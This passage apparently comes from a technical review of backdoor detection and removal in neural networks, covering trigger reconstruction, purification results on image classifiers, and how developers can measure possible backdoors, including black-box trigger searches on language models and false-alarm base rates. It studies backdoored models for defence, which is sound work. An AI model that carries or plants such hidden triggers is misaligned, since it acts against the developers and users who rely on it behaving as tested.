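$$\theta + \rho\, \frac{\theta_0 - \theta}{\|\theta_0 - \theta\|}$$

where $\rho$ sets the distance. It then uses that gradient to update $\theta$. The training data are clean images and images with reconstructed triggers, all correctly labelled. At a 5% poisoning rate, the average ASR after the attempt to restore the backdoor was 4.6% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 1.0% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell from 73.1% to 68.2%.

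Exact purification looks much less effective in Abad and colleagues' experiments. They also fine-tuned on the known trigger with correct labels, but other inputs often still produced the target. The results are compatible because Min and colleagues tested whether the original trigger would start working again, while Abad and colleagues tested different inputs. Without a clean model for comparison, though, we can't tell how much of the remaining response came from the backdoor.

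### What a developer should measure

A developer adapting a downloaded model usually doesn't know whether a trigger exists, so attack success rate (ASR), which can only be measured with the trigger, can't be the main test. Trigger reconstruction and weight perturbation can both produce warning signs without a known trigger. If the developer also has the original base model, they can compare its weights with the downloaded model's. They should run these checks before and after fine-tuning, because a backdoor may weaken, survive or appear during it.

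The developer also needs the same measurements on several clean models with a similar design and training. Without those, they can't tell whether a score of −2.4 or a reconstructed trigger with a 48% success rate is unusual.

*BackFlush* (2026) describes two other signs. ConfGuard checks for unusually high confidence in the model's output, and POTS fine-tunes the model on clean data and tracks how its weights drift. High confidence is the more direct sign of a large margin, but it normally appears only when the input contains something close to the trigger. According to *BackFlush*, searching a large vocabulary for such an input quickly becomes impractical.

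Repeating a test increases both detections and false alarms. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed language models' outputs back to them as new inputs and found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, while 0.17% of rounds on clean models gave a false alarm. If every round were independent, 100 rounds would find a trigger in about 89% of backdoored models and falsely flag about 16% of clean ones. But both false alarms came from the same model, so the risk of false alarms probably varies a lot between models.

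False alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 downloaded models have a backdoor, and a test detects 96% of them with a false alarm rate of 7.5%, as CLIBE did for one type of style trigger. The test would flag about 10 backdoored models and 74 clean ones, so a flag alone would justify investigating a model but wouldn't prove that it has a backdoor.

If a test produces a possible trigger, the developer can measure the dependency directly by running the same inputs with and without the trigger, on both the suspect model and a clean one. They should record the log-odds of the target as well as the ASR, because the ASR can stay close to 100% while the backdoor weakens.
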